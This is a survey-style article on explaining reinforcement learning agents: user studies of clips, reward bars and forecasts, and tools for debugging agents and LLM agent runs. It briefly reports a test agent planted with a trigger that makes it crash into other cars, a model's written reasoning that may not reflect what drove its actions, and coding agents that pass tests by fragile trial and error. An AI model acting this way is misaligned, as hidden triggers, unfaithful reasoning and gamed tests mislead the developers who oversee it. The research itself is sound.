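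For study 1, they recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115, in groups of 27 to 31. Each person saw one kind of explanation for all three agents. For study 2, they recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of 49. Each person saw a different kind of explanation for each agent and so could compare them, but the combination always came last, so practice may have improved its score. Study 1 doesn't have this problem and gave nearly the same result, so practice probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

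People's opinions didn't match their performance. In study 2, 57% ranked COViz first, while 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing". Neither satisfaction nor confidence differed significantly between explanations in either study. In study 1, the group that saw ordinary clips reported the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) but did no better than guessing.

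### Is it the content, or just more to look at?

The two papers tested different combinations of explanations, so their results may not conflict. Septon, Huber and colleagues gave people who already had bars a better selection of moments and found no overall benefit. Amitai and colleagues added clips of two possible futures to the bars, and accuracy rose by 15 to 19 percentage points. Both papers found that bars can help people work out an agent's priorities and that satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to which explanation works. Only the COViz studies tested showing a recording and expected rewards on the same screen.

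A plausible reason for the gain is that clips and bars resolve different ambiguities. A car that is rewarded for being in the right-most lane has to change lanes to get there, so a clip of it moving right fits two different priorities. Bars separate the two rewards. A longer look at the car can help as well, because one that mainly wants the right-hand lane should stop changing lanes once it arrives. Amitai and colleagues found the largest benefit for an agent whose preferences overlapped in this way. (They call it Agent 1 and say that it preferred changing lanes, but in their table of rewards that describes Agent 3.)

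Clips could also make up for a fault in the bars. Both papers use HRA, the method whose components don't share a next action, so the lane-changing bar is calculated as if the car will keep changing lanes, and the right-lane bar as if it will stay in the right-hand lane. Watching the car drive shows which it does. Seven steps may be too few to tell, though. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards arriving at a steady rate, the first seven steps account for only about 7% of the total shown by the bars.

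The studies don't rule out the possibility that people with both displays did better simply because they had more information of any kind. They may also have had more bars. According to the caption to the researchers' example, the bars-only display covers the chosen action, while the bars in the combined display cover both the chosen action and the alternative. If the participants' screens differed in the same way, some of the gain could come from the second set of bars rather than the clips.

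It is also unclear whether clips and bars strengthen each other. In study 1, the group shown ordinary clips scored 31%. Scores were 11 points higher with COViz and 14 points higher with bars. Adding both gains to 31% gives 56%, and the combined group scored 64%. The extra 8 points might reflect a real interaction, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the 8-point difference would be about 7 points. Two explanations that each helped a little, independently of the other, would produce much the same result.

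A study could test whether the content of matching clips helps, beyond the effect of seeing more material, by giving every group the same amount. One group might see expected-reward bars for four moments with the matching clips, another might see bars for eight moments, and a third might see the first group's bars with clips from unrelated moments. If the content of the matching clips helps, the first group should do best. All groups would need bars for the same actions.

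Amitai and colleagues also repeated their main study with moments sampled at random. When those moments were informative, every kind of explanation helped, and the kinds did not differ significantly. When the moments were uninformative, only the combination did better than chance. So a second explanation may matter most when the first one shows an unhelpful moment, which is a reason to combine them when nobody can check which moments were selected.

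### The cost in time and attention

Neither paper compares how long its groups took, although both used completion times to exclude people. Anderson and colleagues did compare times in their strategy game, where some people saw both reward bars and saliency maps. At every decision, seeing both added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added together. Relating the two displays seems to take effort beyond reading each one.

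That work may be worthwhile for someone studying an agent at leisure, but less so for someone who has to act alongside it. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which 38 people worked with an agent and received text explanations, audio explanations or none. People without explanations tended to perform better (p = 0.136), and people with audio improved 2.4 times as fast as those without explanations, but neither difference was significant, nor was any difference in mental load. The study is too small to show whether explanations interfere with working alongside an agent, and it didn't test clips with bars.

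Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the information in stages and letting users control how much they see at once. A viewer could watch the clip first and display the bars only if the car did something puzzling. This would reduce the load, but users would have to notice when they had misunderstood something, and people in these studies were poor judges of that.

### Newer combined displays

COViz forces only one action, so a capable agent can often undo the difference on the next step. TalkToAgent, by Kim and colleagues, holds an alternative for longer. A user can ask what would happen if one pump stayed at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds, or if a simple on-off controller took over. The system simulates the alternative and plots it beside the agent's own trajectory, and can also compare their rewards by source. In one case, the user asked for the opposite behaviour, to stop the water in one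 tank from first moving the wrong way. The simulation showed that this would help that tank but worsen the same problem in the other, and that control would suffer overall. With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in its instructions, the system matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation, but this test did not measure whether users understood the explanations.

Robotics researchers now often show a video and a value estimate together for their own use. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso. They also trained a separate network to predict how many steps remain until success. They scale the prediction to between −1 and 0, so if the longest run of a task takes 1,000 steps and 250 remain, the value is −0.25. They plot this value under frames from the recording, coloured red where it falls and green where it rises. A developer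 can go straight to a red stretch and see what the robot was doing.

*PF-RL* (2026) has similar plots, in which the value levels off or falls when a robot misses its grip or an object slips, then rises again as the robot recovers. *LaST0.5* (2026) treats a sudden drop as an early warning of failure. A few such plots don't show how often the value drops when nothing is wrong, or how often the robot fails without a drop. Developers could measure both by counting drops and failures over many runs.

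These curves are good for locating trouble, but they explain less than reward bars do, because a single line for the whole situation doesn't compare the robot's options or divide its expected reward by source. In Amin and colleagues' system, the value network evaluates recorded actions so that the policy can learn from them, and a separate network controls the robot. A red stretch therefore means the value network's predicted outcome got worse, which may not be why the robot moved as it did.

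*Themis* (2026) is a software framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of clips. During training, it can show people explanations drawn from the policy, the critic or the reward model before they choose. Researchers could use it to test clips with and without reward information on people whose judgements affect an agent. However, an explanation based on the reward model's current scores could persuade people to agree with the model's mistakes, and training on their answers would then strengthen those mistakes.

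## Testing the two kinds of explanation on the same people

Scores from separate studies are a poor way to compare explanations. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compares three such scores. It reports that people earned 37% of the possible points with saliency maps, 60% with reward bars and 50% with the paper's own method, which makes small edits to a game image to try to change the agent's action. But the studies asked different questions. Guessing would have scored 33% in the study of reward bars. In the study of edited images, people who saw no explanation averaged 0.8 points out of 3, or 27%. (The group with the best edited images averaged 1.65, which is 55% rather than 50%.) To rank explanations, researchers need to ask the same questions about the same agents, preferably of the same people.

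Most researchers don't test their explanations on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. Saulières found them in 55 of 238, and Towers in 14 of the 43 papers reviewed for the thesis. The share therefore ranges from about a fifth to a third.

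### What to ask people

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do, and should use questions with right answers. The usual question is what the agent will do next. Researchers can ask this in any situation because the agent's policy determines the right answer. But when there are few actions, people can easily be right by chance, and the drone at its fork has only two. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a game with 4 possible actions and one with 144, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

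Next-action questions also rule out any explanation that includes the next action, and they cover very little of what an agent does. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so someone could predict every turn Pac-Man makes in a corridor without knowing where it is going.

Researchers can instead ask participants to identify an agent's goal. They train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward, and participants choose from a list of goals. This takes more work, and the explanation can't name the goal, so a fair test can't include reward bars labelled "coins". The answer key may also be wrong, because it lists the reward used in training and an agent may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. A participant who watched that agent and answered "reach the right-hand end" would understand it better than one who answered "get the coin", but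 would be marked wrong.

Gyevnar and Towers describe two questions that fall between these extremes. The first is what the agent is trying to do in its next few actions. There is no agreed way to determine this, so researchers would have to label situations by hand. The second is what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Checking whether a proposed change works is easy, but finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computation.

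Researchers can also ask people to choose an agent for a job, as in the first HIGHLIGHTS studies. This is closer to a real decision, but it also tests how well people know the job. In the study by Huber and colleagues, edited images doubled people's scores for naming what mattered to three Pac-Man agents, but did not make them better at choosing which agent would score more or survive longer. The researchers note that people often expect the agent that survives longest to score the most, although an aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts.

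When agents work with people, researchers can measure how well the team does, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the work takes. But a team may do well without using the explanation, and a good player may predict a good agent's moves just by thinking about the game. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a condition with no explanation, or with only a description of the agent's next action.

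Ratings are the easiest results to collect. They show whether people like an explanation, which affects whether they will use it. To find out whether ratings also show that an explanation works, researchers have to ask the same people questions with right answers.

### One hundred people and four explanations

Towers and colleagues did both. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

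- **Eat pellets.** The agent gets 1 point per pellet, which comes to a point every two or three steps.
- **Eat power pellets and ghosts.** It gets 1 point for each, or about one every 20 to 30 steps.
- **Survive.** It gets half a point for every step it stays alive.
- **Lose a life.** It loses half a point for every step it stays alive, so it should try to get caught.

The researchers then chose 20 game situations, five from each agent's play, and explained what each of the four agents would do in every one, so people couldn't tell from a screenshot which agent the question was about. They favoured situations that differed from one another and had large gaps between Q-values, so the results apply to moments when the choice of action mattered.

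Participants saw the screenshot with one of four explanations: a clip of a similar moment (the Dataset Similarity Explanation), a 40-step forecast from Temporal Reward Decomposition with a one-sentence summary, a sentence giving the agent's next action, or a saliency map for the agent's next action, made with the SARFA method.

The 100 participants lived in Britain or North America. Each answered four questions with every explanation, in random order, giving 1,600 answers in total. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The middle rows of the table give the number of correct answers out of about 100.

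| Agent's goal | Clips | Reward forecasts | Next action | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat pellets | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat power pellets and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| **All goals** | **53.0%** | **34.9%** | **28.7%** | **22.5%** |

With 400 answers per explanation, guessing would usually give a score between 21% and 29%. The scores for saliency maps and next actions are both in that range. People who saw clips did clearly better than guessing for every goal. About 5 people would get at least three of their four questions right by guessing. With clips, 44 people did, compared with 9 for forecasts, 8 for next actions and 5 for saliency maps.

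### Where people went wrong

Accuracy with clips ranged from 40.5% for the pellet eater to 69.3% for the agent whose goal was power pellets and ghosts. People mistook the pellet eater for that agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers to 41). Pellets fill the maze, so an agent on its way to a power pellet eats ordinary ones too, and a few seconds of video may not show which kind is its goal. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, 28 answers were "power pellets and ghosts", probably because running at ghosts can look like hunting them. One participant couldn't tell whether an agent had been caught on purpose or by mistake.

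With forecasts, people identified the agent trained to lose lives 50.5% of the time. It was the only one with negative rewards, so its bars pointed down. Accuracy for the other three averaged about 30%, slightly better than guessing among all four goals, because people rarely chose "lose a life" for these agents (24 of 299 answers). Random guessing among the other three goals in the remaining 275 answers would have produced about 92 correct answers, and people got 89. So participants seem to have learned only whether the agent expected gains or losses.

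An accurate forecast contains much more than that. Over 40 steps, it would show 13 to 20 separate points for the pellet eater, only one or two for the power-pellet agent, and a level row of half-points for the survivor. Someone who knew the four reward rules and could read the chart should be able to tell all the agents apart. Someone who looked only at whether the bars pointed up or down, and otherwise guessed, could still score 50%, nearly as much as people scored with clips. Participants using the charts did worse because about half of them didn't connect bars pointing down with an agent trying to lose.

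The next-action sentence, by contrast, often contained too little information. In nine of the 20 situations, agents with different goals preferred the same action. Some sentences also described moves into a wall, which confused several participants. The score of 46 for the survivor is partly due to a preference for the answer "survive", which people also chose in about a third of the cases where it was wrong.

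For saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the maps misled people because the parts of the screen that matter for a goal are different for people and networks. That may be true of the agent trained to lose lives, which 37 people took for the pellet eater and only 16 identified. But the overall pattern is weak evidence that the maps misled people, because the most popular answer would be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time if everyone guessed at random.

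SARFA scored poorly here, but it may still be useful for other tasks. In an earlier study that Towers describes, 40 chess players solved puzzles with or without saliency maps. They got 72% right with SARFA's maps, 57% with none and 25% with another kind of saliency map, so a bad explanation can be much worse than no explanation. The chess players needed to find the pieces that mattered for the next move, which is what SARFA is designed to show, whereas a goal may involve hundreds of moves.

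### Confidence and ratings

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table groups the two lowest levels together and the two highest together, and shows the number of answers in brackets.

| Accuracy when people felt | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Reward forecasts | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
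| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency maps | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

Accuracy rose steadily with confidence only when people saw clips, and even then 43% of the confident answers were wrong. People who saw only the next action felt confident in more than half of their answers, but those answers were barely better than guesses, so someone using that explanation to check an agent would often be wrong without suspecting it.

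Participants also gave each explanation an overall rating after using it. Average ratings for how well it helped them understand the agent's goal were 3.56 out of 5 for clips, 3.50 for the next action, 3.23 for saliency maps and 3.01 for forecasts. Clips and the next action were rated almost equally, even though they were 24 percentage points apart in accuracy. The simplicity of an explanation like "move left" doesn't fully account for this, because the question was about the agent's goal. Forecasts had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy.

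People's ratings also didn't show which of them had understood the forecasts. The 32 people who said the forecasts helped them understand little or nothing got 42% of those questions right, while the 40 who said they had mostly or completely understood got 32%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people know when a forecast has helped them.

Edited images produced a similar result. Huber and colleagues found that people who saw them understood the agents better than people who saw none, but were no more satisfied. With the older of the two editing methods, they were significantly less satisfied, averaging 3.20 out of 5 against 3.77. Some participants complained about visual glitches. The reverse happened with SySLLM's written summaries. Most people preferred them to clips but were no better at matching them to the right agent.

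One possible reason is that people respond to being given an explanation at all, whatever it contains. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess lessons. After a wrong move in practice, learners saw the best move and either no explanation, an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", or a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They then solved new puzzles without help. Their scores depended on how few moves and seconds they needed:

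$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

For instance, a solution in 2 moves and 32 seconds would score 1/√64, or 0.125. The average score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the explanations worked, so the benefit wouldn't have shown up in ratings alone.

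Empty explanations were no more satisfying than none, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to please people. They discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, and people rather than a program wrote the explanations. But a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which includes lessons about Social Security, also reports only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance.

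Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people answered more questions correctly with explanations of when a team of agents would do certain tasks than with a baseline, and they also rated those explanations higher. But the two measures don't always agree, so researchers can't use ratings in place of performance.

### What explains the lead of the clips?

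The 18-point gap between clips and forecasts is large, but the two explanations differed in format as well as content, since one was a video and the other was a chart with a sentence. The clips may have helped more because they were more informative, or because people find it easier to watch a game than to read a graph. One participant wrote, "Hadn't got a clue how to read the charts". *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) favours demonstrations because people in earlier work found raw reward numbers overwhelming. That is a reason to avoid showing people raw numbers, but a clearer display of the same forecast, such as "expects a point every two or three steps", might have done much better.

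The goals also suited clips, because Towers and colleagues chose them partly on the grounds that they should lead to visibly different behaviour. That makes sense for a first test, but it leaves out the cases where clips are weakest, such as agents that behave alike for different reasons. Forecasts should work best for such agents when their predicted rewards come at different times, as they sometimes did for the two pellet-eating agents.

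It is also unclear whether clips of *similar* moments helped more than other clips would have, because no group saw randomly chosen clips of the same agent. Five seconds of Pac-Man eating power pellets might reveal its goal just as well if they came from another part of the game. The HIGHLIGHTS studies compared random clips with clips of important moments, not similar ones. Adding random clips to the goal test would show how much searching for similar moments contributes.

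Participants had little training in the task. They had to answer only one of two introductory questions correctly to continue, and nobody told them whether their later answers were right. Their accuracy was 31.7% on the first question and 30.7% on the last, so practice alone didn't help. Most spent a total of three to six minutes on the 16 questions, and there were no attention checks. People who took longer tended to do slightly better (a correlation of 0.325), which may mean some of the others were answering without reading carefully.

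Experts might do better with forecasts, but the published results don't show whether they do. The caption of the main results table in Towers's thesis mentions an expert user, but the table gives figures only for the survey participants. The 39 participants who said they had experience with AI scored 33.0% overall, compared with 36.2% for the rest. However, they may not have had experience reading reward forecasts, and these scores combine all four explanations. A fairer test would be to recruit people who train reinforcement learning agents, explain the four reward rules to them, and compare how well they score using clips and using forecasts.

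The study also had no group that saw clips and forecasts together. Towers suggests combining them, because clips are easy to understand and forecasts come from the agent's own predictions. The errors in the test make this look promising. For example, a viewer unsure whether Pac-Man was pursuing ordinary or power pellets could check how often the agent predicted a reward. In the highway studies by Amitai and colleagues, clips and reward bars together worked better than either alone. However, those bars showed the sources of reward rather than its timing, and lay people may find sources easier to use.

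### Tests since then

Towers planned to propose a competition for the 2025 NeurIPS conference in which researchers would submit explanations to be tested on the same problem. Studies from 2026 still use different tests. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's next action from a readable version of its policy. They also watch clips of the original and readable policies and rate how much they trust each one's decisions. Neither task requires them to know the agent's goal.

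*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to comparing recordings with information about reward. Participants teach a robot arm by demonstrating tasks. In one condition, they first watch the arm act on the reward function it has learned so far. In another, they receive an explanation of which features of the task that reward function leaves unclear. The researchers then train a new reward function on each person's demonstrations and score the resulting behaviour by the true reward. An explanation scores well only if it helps participants correct the robot, and they don't have to name a goal or predict an action.

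## What users and developers can do with each

Which explanation people can use depends first on what they have access to. A company that buys a delivery robot can film it, but it probably can't see the robot's Q-values, let alone retrain it.

| Explanation | Access needed | Input from experts | Computing | What the viewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | Recordings and Q-values | None | 50 games per agent in the first study | Time for five short clips |
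| Clips of similar moments | Recordings and a measure of similarity | None | A search through 60,000 recorded steps | About ten seconds per decision |
| Clips of moments where two agents would act differently | Both agents, their Q-values and a simulator that can return to an earlier situation | None | 20 games per pair of agents | Time for ten short clips |
| Clips that match a user's query | A simulator | Definitions of everything users can search for | Recording and searching | Training, then up to half an hour of searching |
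| Curve of state values | The critic's output | None | Almost none | Knowledge of what the value predicts |
| Reward bars by source | Usually retraining | Names for the sources | One output per source for each action | Knowledge of what expected reward means |
| Reward forecast by time step | Retraining | None | About seven hours on one graphics processor per Atari agent | Practice in reading the chart |

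The method of MacGlashan and colleagues gives each reward source its own output and otherwise uses the usual update, so developers who plan ahead can include the sources in the first training run and avoid retraining.

The time needed to review explanations can be a bigger problem than the computation needed to generate them. Agents often take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, and Gyevnar and Towers point out that explaining each action separately would leave a developer with hundreds of explanations to review.

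### Choosing between two agents

If everyone agrees on how to score two agents, the best way to choose between them is to run both many times and compare the scores. Clips of the agents are more useful when people want different things, such as a cautious car or a fast one.

Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries are poorly suited to this. Two good agents may rate the same moments as important and act alike in them, so their summaries look similar even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir look instead for moments when the agents disagree:

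1. Let one agent, the leader, play. At every step, check which action the other agent would take.
2. When the actions differ, save the situation and let the other agent play on alone for a few steps (five in Frogger, ten on a simulated highway).
3. Return to the saved situation and let the leader continue.
4. After ten games, swap the roles and play ten more.
5. For each leader, show the five disagreements that matter most, with both agents on screen together.

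To decide which disagreements matter most, they compare the situations in which the two agents end up:

$$\text{Im} = \left| V(s_L) - V(s_D) \right|, \qquad V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)$$

Here s_L is the last situation on the leader's path and s_D is the last on the other agent's path. V_L(s) and V_D(s) are the highest Q-values that the leader and the other agent have in situation s, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling is necessary because settings such as the discount factor can give two agents different Q-values even when they behave identically.

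Suppose both agents value one agent's final situation at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. The score is |1.8 − 0.6| = 1.2. Now suppose each agent values its own final situation at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. Both totals are 1.2, so the score is zero. The ranking therefore picks out moments when both agents rate the same outcome as worse, but it can miss moments when they disagree about which outcome is better. A buyer with particular tastes most needs to see those disagreements.

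The results of two user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people tried to pick the better Frogger agent in each of the three pairs formed from agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. In the second, 45 people judged which of two highway agents gave more weight to a particular factor, such as keeping its distance. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on only one of the two pairs, and Amitai and Amir attribute most of that gap to the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent, which all happened to show it in the bottom lane. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on disagreements to explain how agents' preferences differ.

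The first study doesn't establish why the disagreement clips worked. The clips showed both agents in the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers watched two separate videos, so the side-by-side view might have helped regardless of which moments the clips showed.

### Judging whether an update helped

In a later experiment, *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) kept the side-by-side view but asked people to correct an agent and then judge whether the new version was better. The agent moved around a small grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

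In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked actions they would have changed. The system then chose, from policies that the researchers had trained in advance, the one that agreed with the most corrections. What happened next depended on the group:

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected |
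| Random board | 76 | Both policies side by side on a random board |
| Contrast | 73 | Both policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most |

The control group got every update automatically, while the others could accept or reject each one. In the control group, only 65% of updates raised the agent's average score across 18 test boards.

The contrast group ended up with the policy that had the higher average score significantly more often than each of the other groups. The random-board group also saw the policies side by side, so the choice of board made a difference. The benefit was largest when the new policy was no improvement. In those cases, the contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group, which accepted most of the updates it should have rejected. The reported test result implies that these rates represent 56 of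 77 choices and 29 of 69. The test treats the choices as independent, although some came from the same person, so its p-value of 0.0002 is probably too low. Even so, a gap of 31 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

Clips from the same board did help people judge that board. When the update was an improvement, the same-board group picked the better policy for the corrected board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrast group. Someone who corrects a mistake and then watches the agent avoid it learns how the agent behaves on that board, but not on others.

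The experiment also tested reliance by having participants choose at the end whether they or the agent would play for a cash bonus. In the contrast group only, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. That group's final agents averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group, which had no way to reject a bad update. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups that saw clips.

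The main obstacle to using this method is that Solomon and colleagues chose the contrast boards with the true scoring rule. A system that had its user's true scoring rule could calculate which policy was better. The board with the biggest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains 1 point on 17 boards and loses 8 on one, it is half a point better on average, but the clip would show the loss. A practical system would have to find contrasts without the scoring rule, perhaps from disagreements between the policies, and could show several.

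### Anticipating failures

People who work with an agent also need to know when it will fail, and a single clip can influence their expectations. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people a video of a self-driving car that either succeeded or crashed. Participants then received the car's policy as a decision tree, a program or one of two kinds of text, and predicted the car's next few actions. The video they saw significantly affected how they perceived and used the explanation, as did their experience in computer science. Participants found text easier to use but predicted better with the tree.

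Users may do better to ask about the failure that worries them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a program that answers questions such as why two robots don't do a certain task. The program compares recorded runs and reports which other tasks must be done first and which *may* have to be. It doesn't need Q-values, but someone who knows the domain has to choose the relevant features, and in the worst case each extra feature nearly triples the computation.

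A sudden drop in estimated state value can also warn people of danger. But the estimate drops only for dangers the critic has learned to predict, so the warning is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where people most need it.

### Finding a badly specified reward

Developers can usually see all of an agent's outputs and retrain it, so they have the widest choice of explanations. Yet researchers rarely test explanations on developers. Towers and colleagues designed their goal identification study with debugging in mind but recruited members of the public.

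*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that show what each kind of explanation might contribute. Its examples include a small grid world with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point. One fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Another is reward clipping, which makes both treasures worth 1 point during training.

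Suppose the agent stands at a fork with no way back, one step from the small treasure and four from the large one. If the discount factor is wrongly set to 0.3, the small treasure has a Q-value of 0.3 and the large one 10 × 0.3⁴, or 0.08. If the problem is instead that rewards are clipped to 1 point, the Q-values are 0.99 and 0.96. The agent takes the small treasure in both cases, so the example trajectories are identical. They would alert a developer to a problem but not show what to fix. A forecast of reward by time step, with the discount divided out, would show the large treasure as 10 points in the first case and 1 point in the second.

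Towers and colleagues expect forecasts to help with debugging but haven't tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues used reward components to find that a penalty for falling was keeping a walking robot still. However, they were demonstrating their own method on a standard task, and their agent eventually learned the task even without a fix.

### Locating the step where a run went wrong

A developer can rewind a recording from the crash and look for the decision that caused it, but the mistake may have looked harmless at the time. State values can narrow the search. At each step, the temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things turned out than the critic had predicted:

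$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If a lander's state value falls from 200 to 120 during a step with a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.99, the error is −1 + 118.8 − 200 = −82.2. That step is a good place to start looking for a mistake, but the critic's prediction can change long after the mistake was made. If the lander began its descent too fast and the critic's estimate stayed high until the lander was near the ground, the biggest drop will be there. Bad luck can also cause a drop.

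Dividing a value estimate by reward source can add detail. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted how strongly each reward source influenced a walking robot during one run. The reward for moving forward outweighed the penalty for falling except at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit. After the second, it could no longer move forward and the penalty stayed dominant. A clip would show only that the robot had stopped, while the plot suggests that it preferred standing still to risking a fall.

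The study closest to a test on developers used only clips. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that finds clips that match a query, such as "starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4". Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning investigated a highway agent with a planted fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. The students knew about the collisions and had to find the trigger.

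Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, and the group watched an average of 30 videos each. One of the five who paged through HIGHLIGHTS clips identified it, and that group averaged 47. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first guess after looking for evidence, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users, who couldn't choose which situations to see.

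### Checking predictions of reward

Developers can compare a network's predictions with the rewards in a recording separately for each reward source, which can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. For example, if a lander's network overestimates the landing bonus and the crash penalty by 20 points each, its predicted total is still correct.

MacGlashan and colleagues found their lander's faulty prediction of the landing bonus this way, but they didn't measure whether the method helps other developers find such faults faster.

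Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that could settle some of these questions. A language model acting as a programmer receives a broken agent, its code and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly. It then submits a repaired agent, which earns a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Each P is an agent's performance, and the clean agent is the one without the fault. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. Rachum and colleagues would then subtract the same language model's score with no explanation. Reward decomposition is among the first methods they plan to test, and they may test HIGHLIGHTS later.

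Rachum and colleagues have so far published the design but no results. The language model can read the training code, so it may spot a discount factor of 0.3 without help, which would make every explanation seem worthless. Faults that don't show up in the code, such as training a cooling system on summer weather and using it in winter, should be more informative. They also expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

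### Agents built from language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that write code or use websites. The transcript of a run is a trajectory because it records what the model read, wrote and did, so developers can select and compare transcripts as they would clips of other agents. Transcripts often include the model's written reasoning, but that text may not reflect what determined the model's actions.

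Value estimates are harder to obtain. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, doesn't train a critic, so there is no value network to consult afterwards. Instead, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. In the basic version, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, even if a single step ruined the attempt. The group average roughly estimates the value of the starting point, but not of any later step.

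Developers rely on transcripts to find where a run went wrong. This can be difficult because an agent may fail without any error message, many steps after a bad decision (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *AgentRx* (2026) presents a system that looks for the first failure from which the agent couldn't recover. A language model writes conditions that a correct run should meet, the system checks every step against them, and a second stage uses the violations to identify that failure. The researchers annotated 170 failed runs by hand and report that their system located failures 75% better on average than earlier methods.

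Developers can also compare a failed run with successful ones. In an example from *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this kind of analysis traced a failure to step 3, where the agent had followed a link to the wrong page, "The Chair (2007 film)". But successful runs aren't always good models. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites evidence that many coding agents pass their tests through fragile trial and error. It also cites a study of 9,374 runs in which longer runs failed more often, but the pattern reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. A developer who compared transcripts without controlling for difficulty might wrongly conclude that the agent should stop sooner.

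*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs. But the agent isn't always at fault. In the hand-made part of one collection of failures, 45% of runs ended when the model provider's content filter caused a crash and the surrounding software then produced an answer that no agent had written. Searching those transcripts for a fatal decision by the agent would not explain the failure.

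Researchers can also train a value predictor for a model that has already been trained. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks, called probes, on a language model's internal activity. One probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Another predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. The researchers measured this change by having the model finish its answer many times from before and after each paragraph. If 80% of attempts succeed before a paragraph and 30% after it, the change is −0.5. In one example, the signal dipped at the paragraph where the reasoning went wrong.

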